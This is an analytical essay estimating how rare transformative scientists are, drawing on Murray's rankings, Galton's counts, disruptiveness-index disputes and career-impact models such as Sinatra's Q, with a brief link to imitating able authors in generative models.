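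Murray says that reputations also change less over time than people assume. His example is Johann Sebastian Bach, who would have ranked lower in 1800 than he does today but would already have been a major figure.

Murray himself raises the objection that the sources agree because they copy from one another. Copying could make their agreement misleading. Suppose that half of the variation in how much space reference works give each scientist reflects real contributions, 40% comes from errors that all the works inherited from the same tradition, and 10% comes from each author's own errors. Any two works would then have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging many works would remove the individual errors but not the inherited ones, so the average would have a correlation of only about 0.75 with real contribution. Comparing the works with each other could not reveal the inherited errors, because every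 work shares them.

Murray's best answer is that science leaves less room for inherited taste than art does, because historians can check who discovered something first. He also reports that Chinese and Indian texts don't claim any significant set of discoveries that Western experts reject. These are good reasons to trust that the people on the lists made the discoveries credited to them, but they don't show how much each discovery mattered. A stable ranking also doesn't show where to draw the line, since everyone could agree on the order of the first thousand scientists and still disagree about whether ten of them or all thousand had transformed a field.

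### Which way the biases push

Histories tend to give the last century or so more attention than it will eventually deserve, which makes K too high. Ten of the top 15 in the physicists' poll did their best-known work after 1895. A reader complained in a letter published by the American Physical Society that the poll favoured modern figures and theorists. The reader's first choice was Archimedes, who had received two votes in the poll. Murray stopped at 1950 to limit this problem.

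But stopping early, or waiting for a consensus, leaves out people whose work has not yet had its effect. Gregor Mendel's paper on heredity appeared in 1866, and biologists took little notice of it until 1900. If recognition usually took 35 years and the number of people entering research grew by 4% a year, about 75% of all researchers to date would have started too recently to be recognized. If these newer researchers were as likely as earlier ones to transform a field, a list of 100 recognized scientists would eventually grow to about 400. This is probably an overestimate, since many discoveries win recognition much faster than Mendel's did, but leaving out recent researchers could easily cause a larger error than overrating the twentieth century.

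Fame also attracts credit. Murray describes a hundred young scientists who submit equally good papers to a leading journal that has room for only a few. The lucky ones become better known, which helps them to get their next papers published and noticed. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the biblical verse in which those who already have much receive more. It concentrates credit on a few names, so it tends to make K too low. (Near-simultaneous discoveries, such as Alfred Russel Wallace's and Darwin's of natural selection, give the better-known person plenty of opportunity to collect it.)

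Women and scientists outside the West are probably underrepresented, which also makes K too low. Only 88 of Murray's 4,002 people are women, and the physicists' poll named two, Marie Curie and Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin. In her 1925 thesis, Payne-Gaposchkin found that stars are mostly hydrogen, but the senior astronomer Henry Norris Russell persuaded her to dismiss the result as almost certainly wrong. Russell reached the same conclusion four years later and got much of the credit for a long time. De Courson and colleagues note that Ibn al-Shatir, a Muslim astronomer who died in 1375, helped to develop models mathematically equivalent to those Copernicus proposed about 150 years later. Of the two, only Copernicus got any votes in the poll, and he got two.

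Murray accepts that sexism kept many women from achieving what they could have, but denies that the reference works overlook much of what women did achieve. A woman whom the universities turned away, and who never did any research, is missing from both N and K. Only researchers who did transformative work without getting the credit make K too low. If they were as numerous as the people on the lists, K would double and the rarity would fall by one bit.

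Credit is harder to assign when a large team makes the discovery. Three people shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in physics for the first detection of gravitational waves, but the paper announcing it had about a thousand authors. Counting only the prizewinners leaves out most of the people who made the discovery possible, while counting every author would add as many names for one paper as Gascoigne allowed for 450 years of science. The Atlas Society's *Charles Murray's Human Accomplishment* praises Murray's book for recognizing that exceptional creativity comes from individuals, but the book lists only individuals, so its list could hardly support any other conclusion.

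### Ten, a hundred or a thousand

A strict count gives a K of 10. It includes only people who changed how a whole science works, with at most one or two names for each revolution. Newton, Galileo, Lavoisier, Darwin and Einstein would be on most versions of this list. The other five places are harder to fill. In Murray's eight scientific categories, which include mathematics, medicine and technology, 14 people rank first or tie for first, so a list of ten can't fit even all of them.

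The central value is 100 scientists. This would allow for three or four people for each of about 30 major revolutions, or about a dozen in each of Murray's categories. Maxwell, Michael Faraday, Louis Pasteur, Kepler and Bohr would qualify. All of them changed the basic theory or method of a large field, but a historian listing only ten scientists might leave any of them out.

A K of 1,000 includes several hundred smaller revolutions, each affecting a branch of a science. It could include Davy, Bichat, Payne-Gaposchkin, the discoverer of X-rays Wilhelm Röntgen, and the plate tectonics pioneer Tuzo Wilson. This is close to the size of Gascoigne's list, but it also has to cover the twentieth century, so the standard for earlier scientists must be stricter than Gascoigne's. It also allows for the possibility that the lists miss many people. If they missed three-quarters of those who belong in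 the central group because of late recognition, and half of the rest because of lost credit, the true number would be 800.

The borders between these groups are arbitrary. Maxwell came third in the physicists' poll and would be among the first ten if physics had a few more places. Mendel could go in any of the three groups. He belongs near the top if we count him as the founder of genetics, but much lower if, as some historians argue, he didn't discover the laws of inheritance named after him.

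## The implied quantiles and how they change by era

Dividing each of the three values of K by each of the three values of N gives nine possible rarities. The table also expresses them in bits and in standard deviations (SD) above the average of a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

| | N = 10 million | N = 30 million | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (13.3 bits, 3.7 SD) | 1 in 30,000 (14.9 bits, 4.0 SD) | 1 in 100,000 (16.6 bits, 4.3 SD) |
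| K = 100 | 1 in 100,000 (16.6 bits, 4.3 SD) | 1 in 300,000 (18.2 bits, 4.5 SD) | 1 in 1 million (19.9 bits, 4.8 SD) |
| K = 10 | 1 in 1 million (19.9 bits, 4.8 SD) | 1 in 3 million (21.5 bits, 5.0 SD) | 1 in 10 million (23.3 bits, 5.2 SD) |

The choice of K matters about twice as much as the choice of N. Across the table, K varies by a factor of 100 (6.6 bits) and N by a factor of 10 (3.3 bits). Even a perfect census of everyone who ever did research would leave two-thirds of the range in bits, because historians would still disagree about what counts as transforming a field.

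The top 10 scientists are too few to measure a rate, even though historians agree most about the greatest few. If history ran again with the same underlying odds, a count expected to be 10 could easily come out as 5 or 16, while a count expected to be 100 would usually land between 80 and 120.

Ten people are an even poorer guide to how quickly scientists thin out toward the top. Suppose the share of scientists with an eminence score above x is proportional to 1/x^α. An estimate of α from the top k people has a standard error of about α/√k, so with ten people a true α of 1 could easily come out as 0.7 or 1.3. Reaching a rank ten times rarer takes a score 10 times higher if α is 1, 27 times higher if α is 0.7, and only about 6 times higher if α is 1.3.

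### What the standard deviations mean

The 4.5 standard deviations in the central case are only a rank of 1 in 300,000 converted to a position on a normal curve. Nothing in the estimate shows that scientific achievement follows such a curve, and the very uneven paper counts and eminence scores suggest that it doesn't.

The Victorian statistician Francis Galton assumed in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that natural ability follows the normal curve. Galton first met the curve in a book on probability by the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, according to Karl Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*. The curve closely fitted the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers, and Galton reasoned that it must also fit the size of people's brains and therefore their mental ability. He checked this against the marks of 73 candidates for the military college at Sandhurst, which fitted fairly well, but a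 sample that small can't show whether the curve still holds at 1 in a million.

Galton's figures from Cambridge fit a normal curve badly. He obtained the marks of the top 100 mathematics students in each of two years. About half of the 200 scored under 1,000, and the best scored 7,634. Calculations from his table put that top score more than five standard deviations above the average. Under a normal curve, fewer than one in 3 million candidates would score that high. The list leaves out the weaker three-quarters of the students, which explains some of the lopsidedness but probably not all of it.

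### Galton's ranks

Galton's counts are more useful here than his curve. He wanted to show that ability runs in families, as part of an argument for selectively breeding people, but the counts don't depend on that argument.

He started with *Men of the Time*, a biographical handbook with 2,500 names, half of them American or Continental. Since recognition tends to come late, he looked only at British men over 50. The handbook listed about 850, and he judged 500 of them to be well known to people familiar with literary and scientific society. The British Isles had about 2 million men of that age, so the 500 were 250 in a million. He then went through *The Times*' list of notable deaths in 1868 and found about 50 men of the same standard. About 210,000 men over 45 died each year, which gave 238 in a million. Older obituaries gave similar results.

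Galton therefore used "eminent" for a position that 1 man in 4,000 reaches, or 12.0 bits. His counts agree with each other, but he decided who was eminent in all of them, so the agreement may only show that he applied a consistent standard. He refused to extend the list to the best 1 in 1,000 because he thought that accident and opportunity had too much influence at that level and that he couldn't tell general eminence from local reputation.

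Galton's "illustrious" men are 1 in a million, or 19.9 bits. He described them as men whom the whole intelligent part of the nation mourns, but gave no count for this figure. His table of natural ability also has a top class of 1 in a million, but only because he set the class boundaries so that the three highest classes together came to about 250 in a million. He took the numbers in between from the normal curve.

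These ranks can't be compared directly with the rarity of transformative scientists, because Galton's eminent men include actors, generals and royalty. Men of science and naturalists fill only about 220 of the handbook's 2,500 entries. If they made up the same share of his more select group, men eminent in science would be about 1 in 45,000.

The populations also differ. Galton divided by all men of a certain age, whereas N includes only researchers, who are already a selected group. He knew that selection matters, and pointed out that universities take students more or less at random with respect to muscular strength but attract much of the country's scholastic talent.

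Galton's figures for Cambridge show how large the effect can be. About 250,000 young men in Britain reached university age each year, so a 1-in-a-million scholar appeared every four years. If Cambridge attracted one in five of these scholars, it would get one every 20 years (Galton wrote ten, but his numbers give 20). About 8,500 students would take degrees in that time, so the same person would be 1 in a million among British men and 1 in 8,500 at Cambridge, a difference of almost 7 bits.

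About 18 million of the world's 8.1 billion people, or 1 in 450, are researchers today. That is 8.8 bits, and adding it to the central case gives 27.0 bits, or 1 in 135 million people. This is an upper limit on how rare the necessary ability is, since it assumes nobody outside research could have done as well.

### Before and after 1900

The central case combines two different periods. Suppose 50 of the 100 transformative scientists worked before 1900 and 50 after. Gascoigne's catalogue has about 12,000 practitioners up to 1900, which makes the earlier group 1 in 240, or 7.9 bits. Nearly all of the 30 million researchers came later, so the more recent group is 1 in 600,000, or 19.2 bits. Taken at face value, these figures imply that transformative scientists have become 2,500 times rarer.

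Much of this gap arises because the later total includes people who did a few years of research and left no trace, while the catalogue omits such people. If we replace the catalogue count with the growth estimate of 150,000 to 300,000 researchers by 1900, the earlier scientists are between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000.

Late recognition makes the count since 1900 too low. On the generous assumption that recognition always takes as long as it did for Mendel, the 50 scientists since 1900 would eventually become about 200, or 1 in 150,000.

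| What the comparison allows for | Up to 1900 | Since 1900 | How many times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (catalogued names only) | 1 in 240 | 1 in 600,000 | 2,500 |
| Lost names | 1 in 3,000 to 6,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 100 to 200 |
| Lost names and late recognition | 1 in 3,000 to 6,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 25 to 50 |

Diluted credit could explain a little more of the gap. Quantum mechanics has five founders by a strict count and nine by a generous one. If lists omitted the same share of contributors to every modern advance, but none to earlier ones, the remaining gap would shrink by almost half. The true effect is probably smaller, because earlier scientists also had collaborators and assistants who are now forgotten.

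Counting only people with doctorate-level training narrows the gap by less than a factor of two. It reduces N from 30 million to 10 million, but the same growth calculation then gives only 90,000 to 190,000 people before 1900.

The equal split between the periods is also an assumption. If histories overrate recent science and a fair list would put two-thirds of the 100 before 1900, the gap would double.

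### Are the remaining problems harder?

A gap of 25 to 50 times is still large, and one explanation is that earlier scientists solved the easier problems. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of this idea on economic data. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of the economy's productivity divided by the number of researchers. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

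The same thing happened within particular technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by around 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. So the national figure probably doesn't just reflect researchers spreading across more products.

The factor of 41 falls within the factor of 25 to 50 that the corrections leave unexplained, but this is mostly a coincidence. Bloom and his co-authors count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea, so going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. They acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their measure of research effort also includes spending on software, books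 and films. Economic growth is only a loose guide to how many basic theories are left to discover or overturn.

The writer Phil Goetz made a comparison closer to the one between Newton's era and ours. In an informal count from four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He hasn't published the analysis, and he guessed the growth in the number of scientists from the number of journals, which also grew by three to four orders of magnitude. He later doubted this guess, because both papers per scientist and authors per paper have increased. If the guess is right, the number of significant advances per year hardly changed, and advances per scientist fell because the number of scientists grew.

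Holden Karnofsky's *Where's Today's Beethoven?* found something similar in a list of acclaimed scientists that stops in 1950. The number of acclaimed scientists rose over the centuries, both in total and per person. It fell only relative to the "effective population", Karnofsky's estimate of how many people had the education and living conditions to do first-rate work. He calls that number very hard to quantify, but any reasonable estimate would grow faster than the population and so produce some decline.

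In all these comparisons, output stays fairly steady while the number of researchers grows fast. This is what one would expect if problems were getting harder, but also if historians recognized only a fixed number of great scientists per century, however many deserved it.

Karnofsky gave more weight to this possibility in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*. One reader compared a year with 100 serious books to a year with 10,000, and pointed out that critics can discuss only a few in either case. Karnofsky agreed that this is probably a big part of the explanation. But he argued that if the number of people in a field grew 100-fold, the very best recent work should be better than the very best old work, and critics don't rate it that way. His argument relies on the judgment of critics, who may favour whatever they grew up with or whatever founded their field. Bloom's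 figures don't depend on reputation, so they are better evidence that discovery takes more effort, though they measure growth rather than transformations of a science.

The additional researchers may also be less likely to make great discoveries. In response to Karnofsky, Ben Todd suggested that perhaps 1 in 10 million people is a top innovator, and that more education and urbanization don't change this. If so, expanding research would add many competent scientists but few transformative ones. Karnofsky finds this hard to believe because innovation was concentrated in a few places for much of history, which suggests that surroundings matter a lot.

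### The dispute over disruptiveness

Citations also provide evidence. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) concluded in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* that new work increasingly builds on earlier research instead of replacing it. They analysed more than 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Analysis of millions of papers and patents suggests science is becoming less disruptive*.

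Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later papers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If 8 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite it along with its references, and 10 cite only the references, the index is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A paper that made its predecessors obsolete would score close to 1, and one that only drew attention to them would score close to −1. The average score fell steadily over the period.

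*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to references missing from the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the original histograms. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also checked 100 papers that another database, SciSciNet, listed as having a perfect score and no references, and found that 93 did have references. The average may therefore have fallen mainly because databases have improved.

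Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet was the wrong database for this test. About 20% of the SciSciNet entries they could match were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's series. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, Web of Science, the database behind the original study, included 48 and recorded the references correctly for 45. When Park and colleagues left out every SciSciNet paper without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

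Part of the disagreement is about scale. Most papers have very similar scores, so adding 0.08 to a middle-ranked paper's score would lift it above 93% of the others. A decline that is barely visible on a graph of average scores can therefore be large when measured in ranks.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the latest overview, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. It is not an independent verdict, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors and the team found most of the studies by searching for work that cites four articles about the measure. However, some of the studies don't use citations, including one that analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But Petersen and others studied 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found changes no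 larger than noise once they controlled for other factors. Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline had happened earlier and that Petersen's team excluded papers with fewer than ten references.

Average disruptiveness has probably fallen, though by less than the original graphs suggested. But the average has little bearing on scientists as rare as 1 in 300,000. Park and colleagues report average scores of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers and 0.040 for ordinary papers, a small difference on a scale from −1 to 1.

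The number of highly disruptive works is more relevant, and it hasn't fallen. According to a *Nature* news report on the 2023 study, republished by Portside, this number stayed about the same from 1945 to 2010. A 2025 analysis of 41 million papers by Li and others, which Wu and colleagues include in their inventory, found it stable from 1965 to 2020. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports an increase in highly disruptive patents since 1980, especially in information technology. If the number of researchers grew by 3.9% a year and the number of highly disruptive papers stayed the same, there were about one-eighth as many per researcher in 2020 as in 1965. Citations therefore show the same pattern as the lists of great scientists, with steady output from a growing workforce.

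### Which ratio to use for future discoveries

The ratio since 1900 is the better guide to future discoveries because future scientists will work on problems that are still open, in a profession much closer to today's than to that of 1750. The earlier ratio also depends heavily on how many forgotten people we add to the catalogue.

Since 1900, transformative scientists have been 1 in 600,000 if we count only those already recognized, and 1 in 150,000 if recognition is usually as slow as it was for Mendel. The central case of 1 in 300,000 is a factor of two from each, so it doesn't need to change.

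The ratio may keep falling. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) repeats the estimate by Bloom and his co-authors that research productivity halves every 13 years. If the same were true of transformative work, it would become one bit rarer every 13 years. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, also expects scientific output to stagnate further by default. He thinks the most likely ways to avoid this are a larger population, more people with the chance to become scientists, and artificial intelligence.

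Young fields could be an exception. Wu and colleagues list studies that found rising disruptiveness in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. Someone who opens a new field, as Alan Turing did with computer science, may find many important problems that nobody has tried yet. For the first people in such a field, the pre-1900 ratio of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000 could be more accurate than the central case, which would make transformative work about 6 bits less rare. But by Karnofsky's rough count, only three or four natural or formal sciences of that importance have appeared since 1800.

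## How much of a scientist's rank is lasting ability

A rank of 1 in 300,000 describes achievement, which takes luck as well as ability. A prompt or further training can make a generative model write more like an able physicist, because ability is a lasting trait that shows in most of what an author writes. But neither can put the model in Einstein's position in 1905, when mechanics and electromagnetism were plainly inconsistent and nobody had reconciled them.

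Suppose 1 researcher in 10,000 is able enough to transform a field, and 1 in 30 of those people gets a suitable opportunity and succeeds. Then 1 researcher in 300,000 transforms a field. A model would only have to imitate an author as rare as 1 in 10,000 (13.3 bits), but 29 of every 30 careers it imitated would not transform a field. If rank were entirely ability, the model would have to imitate an author as rare as 1 in 300,000, but almost every attempt would succeed.

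### Shockley's hurdles

William Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics. Shockley (1957) reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* that some laboratory scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in simple tasks such as running a mile.

Shockley explained the gap by treating a paper as a series of hurdles. The Dynamic Ecology blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists the eight he named: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. In his model, a person's publishing rate is proportional to the product of their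 chances of clearing each hurdle. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight therefore publishes about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average person.

If a scientist's output is the product of many independent abilities, its logarithm is a sum, and such sums tend to follow a normal curve. Output therefore tends to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, even if each ability varies only moderately.

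By the same arithmetic, a scientist can reach a very rare rank without any very rare ability. If the eight abilities are independent, 1 person in 5⁸, or 1 in 390,625, is in the best fifth on all of them, which is close to the central case. The abilities are probably correlated, which would make such people more common. A single severe weakness can also remove most of the advantage from other strengths, unless a collaborator makes up for it. Someone who is 50% above average at all eight hurdles publishes 26 times the average, but someone who is 50% above average at seven and clears the eighth only a tenth as often as the average person publishes 1.7 times the average.

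Shockley's model explains how many papers a scientist publishes, and several of his hurdles concern finishing and publishing more than discovery. Commenters on the blog post also pointed out that the Matthew effect, in which early success brings resources for further success, would produce the same lopsided distribution, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from its shape alone.

It also says little about the extreme top. The physicist Clarence Zener reanalysed Shockley's data on the assumption that each ability has a maximum and that people are spread evenly between zero and that maximum. The average person then has half the maximum of each ability, so the best possible output with n abilities is 2ⁿ times the average. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, found that three abilities fitted well. At Los Alamos, 161 men had published 258 papers in four years, an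 average of 1.6, and the model put the limit at 8 times that, or about 13. (Zener was pleased with the number three, because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigor. The fit gives only the number of abilities and doesn't identify them.)

With three such abilities, a person who ranks 1 in 1,000 produces 6.6 times the average and a person who ranks 1 in 300,000 produces 7.8 times, close to the limit of 8. The best would therefore produce only slightly more than the very good. A lognormal distribution has no such limit. But a sample of 161 people is too small to show what happens at 1 in 300,000, and Zener (1970) found that more varied groups need more factors. With eight factors, the limit would be 256 times the average.

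### A best paper can come at any time

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tried to separate luck from ability by following whole careers. The main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years.

A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in their sequence of papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, whereas John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists do tend to have their greatest success early or in mid-career, but only because they publish most then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the ages at which the biggest successes came hardly changed.

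If luck were the only thing that mattered, physicists who wrote equally many papers would have similar records, apart from chance. They don't. Highly cited papers come mostly from people whose other papers also do well. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

impact = Q × luck,

where Q is constant for each person, and the luck factor is a fresh random draw for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everybody. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. Someone with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best one can expect 30 citations, while the best of 100 papers by someone with a Q of 10 can expect 250.

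Q was stable over time. For 95.1% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the Q calculated from the first half of their career matched the Q from the second half, within the range expected from chance. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, most-cited paper or number of papers.

Q comes from the average of the logarithms of a person's citation counts, so one great success barely changes it. It therefore measures consistency well, but it poorly measures a career like Mendel's, which rests on a single, long-neglected paper.

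### How rare the ability might be

Sinatra and colleagues estimated that, on a logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21. Luck therefore accounts for about 82% of the variation in impact between papers, and Q for about 18%.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how able a transformative scientist needs to be. Suppose every scientist writes 50 papers, and a career counts as transformative if its best paper has an impact that only 1 career in 300,000 achieves. Since each career has 50 chances, about 1 paper in 15 million has that impact. The table shows how likely scientists with different values of Q are to write such a paper.

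| How rare the researcher's Q is | Chance of a transformative career |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 190 |

High Q greatly improves a scientist's chance of a transformative career, but very high Q is so rare that most such careers belong to scientists with lower Q. The typical scientist who succeeds has a Q rarity of only about 1 in 85, or 6.4 bits, and nearly all scientists with a Q that high never have a transformative career.

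The result depends heavily on luck's share. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 28 kinds of creative career and included 1.2 million scientists. Luck explained more of the variation than Q in every field, but its share was only 52% to 56% in the sciences named in the paper, with theoretical computer science near the bottom and astronomy near the top. If luck's share is 55%, the same calculation gives a typical Q of 1 in 5,000 (12.3 bits) instead of 1 in 85.

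The difference may come from who was counted. Every physicist in the main sample of the 2016 study had a career of at least 20 years, and when a profession drops its weaker members, those who remain have more similar Q values. If that explains the difference, the lower share for luck fits the whole researcher population better. Both results also extend a lognormal curve far beyond the data and use citations as a proxy for transformation. They make it plausible that the ability is considerably less rare than 1 in 300,000, but they don't establish how rare it is.

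### Whether Q is ability

A stable personal factor isn't necessarily talent. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledged that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a person's education, university or field. A physicist who spent a whole career at a famous department would have a stable advantage, but would lose it if the papers listed a different department.

M. V. Simkin, an electrical engineer, went further and disputed that consistent success is evidence of talent. In one model of citation, a scientist writing a paper picks a few earlier papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. Papers that already have many citations are then copied more often, so they gain more citations than others that are just as good. The original model couldn't explain why the same people keep writing highly cited papers, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that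 an upgraded version can. Simkin's 2020 paper, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, makes a similar argument against Janosov and colleagues. Citation data alone can't settle how much talent matters, because a model without talent can reproduce them, but that doesn't show that talent is unimportant.

A person's advantage may also last only for a while. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied people who publish software packages on GitHub, and measured a work's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They calculated the correlation between the impacts of two works by the same person that were k works apart, and fitted the formula

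r(k) = A + Bρᵏ.

The constant A is the part of the correlation that remains however far apart two works are, as it would if the cause were a permanent trait. The second term shrinks with distance, as it would if one success helped the next few. In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, the permanent part explained only about a fifth of the persistence in impact, and they suspect that even this part includes visibility and position as well as skill. However, most of the works had no measurable impact, and keeping them in the data makes the permanent part look smaller than it is. The physicists' Q also looks more durable, since it changed little between the two halves of a career.

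*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) keeps the Q model but lets a person's Q rise for a limited period. Einstein's 1905 papers on light quanta, Brownian motion and special relativity would fit this pattern. He spent his last decades on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that most physicists considered a dead end. If hot streaks are common, a model conditioned on a great scientist's whole output would imitate a lot of weaker work.

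Circumstances also affect the timing of a best paper. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the biggest success comes at a random time for scientists in general, but not for university researchers over the 11 years around their tenure decision. The pressure of that decision, or the freedom after it, presumably changes what people work on.

### Whether someone else would have done it

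In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, which both Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed. A more recent example is the jet engine. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, inventors in Britain and Germany developed it at practically the same time, although they either had no connection with the aircraft industry or weren't engine specialists.

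Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries are normally multiple, meaning that two or more people make them independently. He thought many discoveries look unique only because the other people working on them gave up when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, most of them involving two people. In his view, great scientists take part in many multiples. Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32, so it took a whole group of less famous scientists to match him.

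If Merton is right, some people on the list of transformative scientists won close races. If each winner had one equally able rival, the necessary ability would be one bit less rare. With ten such rivals each, it would be about 3.5 bits less rare.

But frequent multiples don't show that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose the discoveries within reach at some time have an average of one finder each, distributed at random. Under the Poisson distribution, 37% of them would have no finder, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. Of the discoveries made, 42% would be multiples, even though more than a third of those available would be missed. Derek de Solla Price used a similar calculation about blindfolded men picking apples.

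The similarity of the discoveries also matters. Kuhn counted a dozen people who came close to discovering the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, but they started from different problems and few meant quite the same thing by it. A list that counts every partial discovery will make advances look more inevitable than they were.

Einstein's own work provides an example of each kind. He had close rivals on special relativity, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of its mathematics by 1905. But he had no close rivals for most of the eight years he worked on general relativity. Others were trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, but he was almost alone in thinking that gravity was the curvature of spacetime. The mathematician David Hilbert reached the field equations at nearly the same time as Einstein in November 1915, but he took up the problem after Einstein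 had lectured on it in Göttingen that summer. Without Einstein, special relativity would probably have come only a few years later, but nobody knows how long general relativity would have taken.

### Talent that never reached science

Some able people never get the chance to compete. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in math scores at around age nine explained less than a third of the gap. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors.

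Counting these people changes the estimate of how rare the ability is in the general population, but not the rarity of 1 in 300,000 among researchers, because they aren't researchers. The central case assumed that nobody outside research could have done as well, which implied that at most 1 in 135 million people have the ability. If science misses talent to the same extent as invention does, the figure would be about 1 in 34 million. The comparison with invention is loose, because holding a patent is far more common than transforming a science.

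*Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, 2020) used a more direct measure of ability, teenagers' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Participants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with equally high scores. An Olympiad score measures speed at problems with known answers, so it can miss qualities that matter in research, but it is hard to see why those qualities would be so much scarcer in poor countries among people with the same score.

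### How far apart are the best?

If eminence scores follow Lotka's formula, someone who ranks 1 in 300,000 scores about 300 times as high as someone who ranks 1 in 1,000. If we extend the curve for the physicists' Q to the same two ranks, the higher Q is only 1.9 times the lower. Either small differences in ability produce much larger differences in achievement, or Q misses much of what sets the best scientists apart.

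In Shockley's model, being 10% better at each of eight hurdles more than doubles a person's output. Priority can also magnify small differences, since a scientist who finishes a month before an equally able rival may get nearly all the credit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at MIRI, argues in *Einstein's Superpowers* that people confuse the rarity of Einstein's fame with the rarity of his mind. If Einstein had picked a less important problem, given up after a few years, or lost the race to someone else, he would have been one of many brilliant people who did nothing memorable. Yudkowsky thinks such people usually lack an important problem, a new way to approach it, and the persistence to keep working on it for years.

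The first commenter on the post replied that Einstein may have chosen the right problem, and avoided the wrong turns, because he was more able. Much of the dispute is about whether choosing problems well is part of ability. The Q model can't resolve this, because someone who consistently chose better problems would have consistently higher citations and therefore a higher Q. Sinatra and colleagues found no correlation between Q and luck, but luck in their model is only the variation from one of a person's papers to the next.

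Another commenter listed Einstein's strokes of luck, including his friendship with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who helped him with the geometry that general relativity required. But a less able physicist with the same friend might not have known what to ask him.

The opposite view is that the best scientists are far better than the rest. The Soviet physicist and Nobel laureate Lev Landau ranked physicists on a logarithmic scale on which each additional point meant a tenth of the contribution. He put Newton at 0, Einstein at 0.5, several founders of quantum mechanics at 1, and himself first at 2.5 and later at 2. By his first estimate, Einstein had contributed 100 times as much as he had. Landau was well placed to judge, but he was ranking contributions, which also depend on luck and opportunity.

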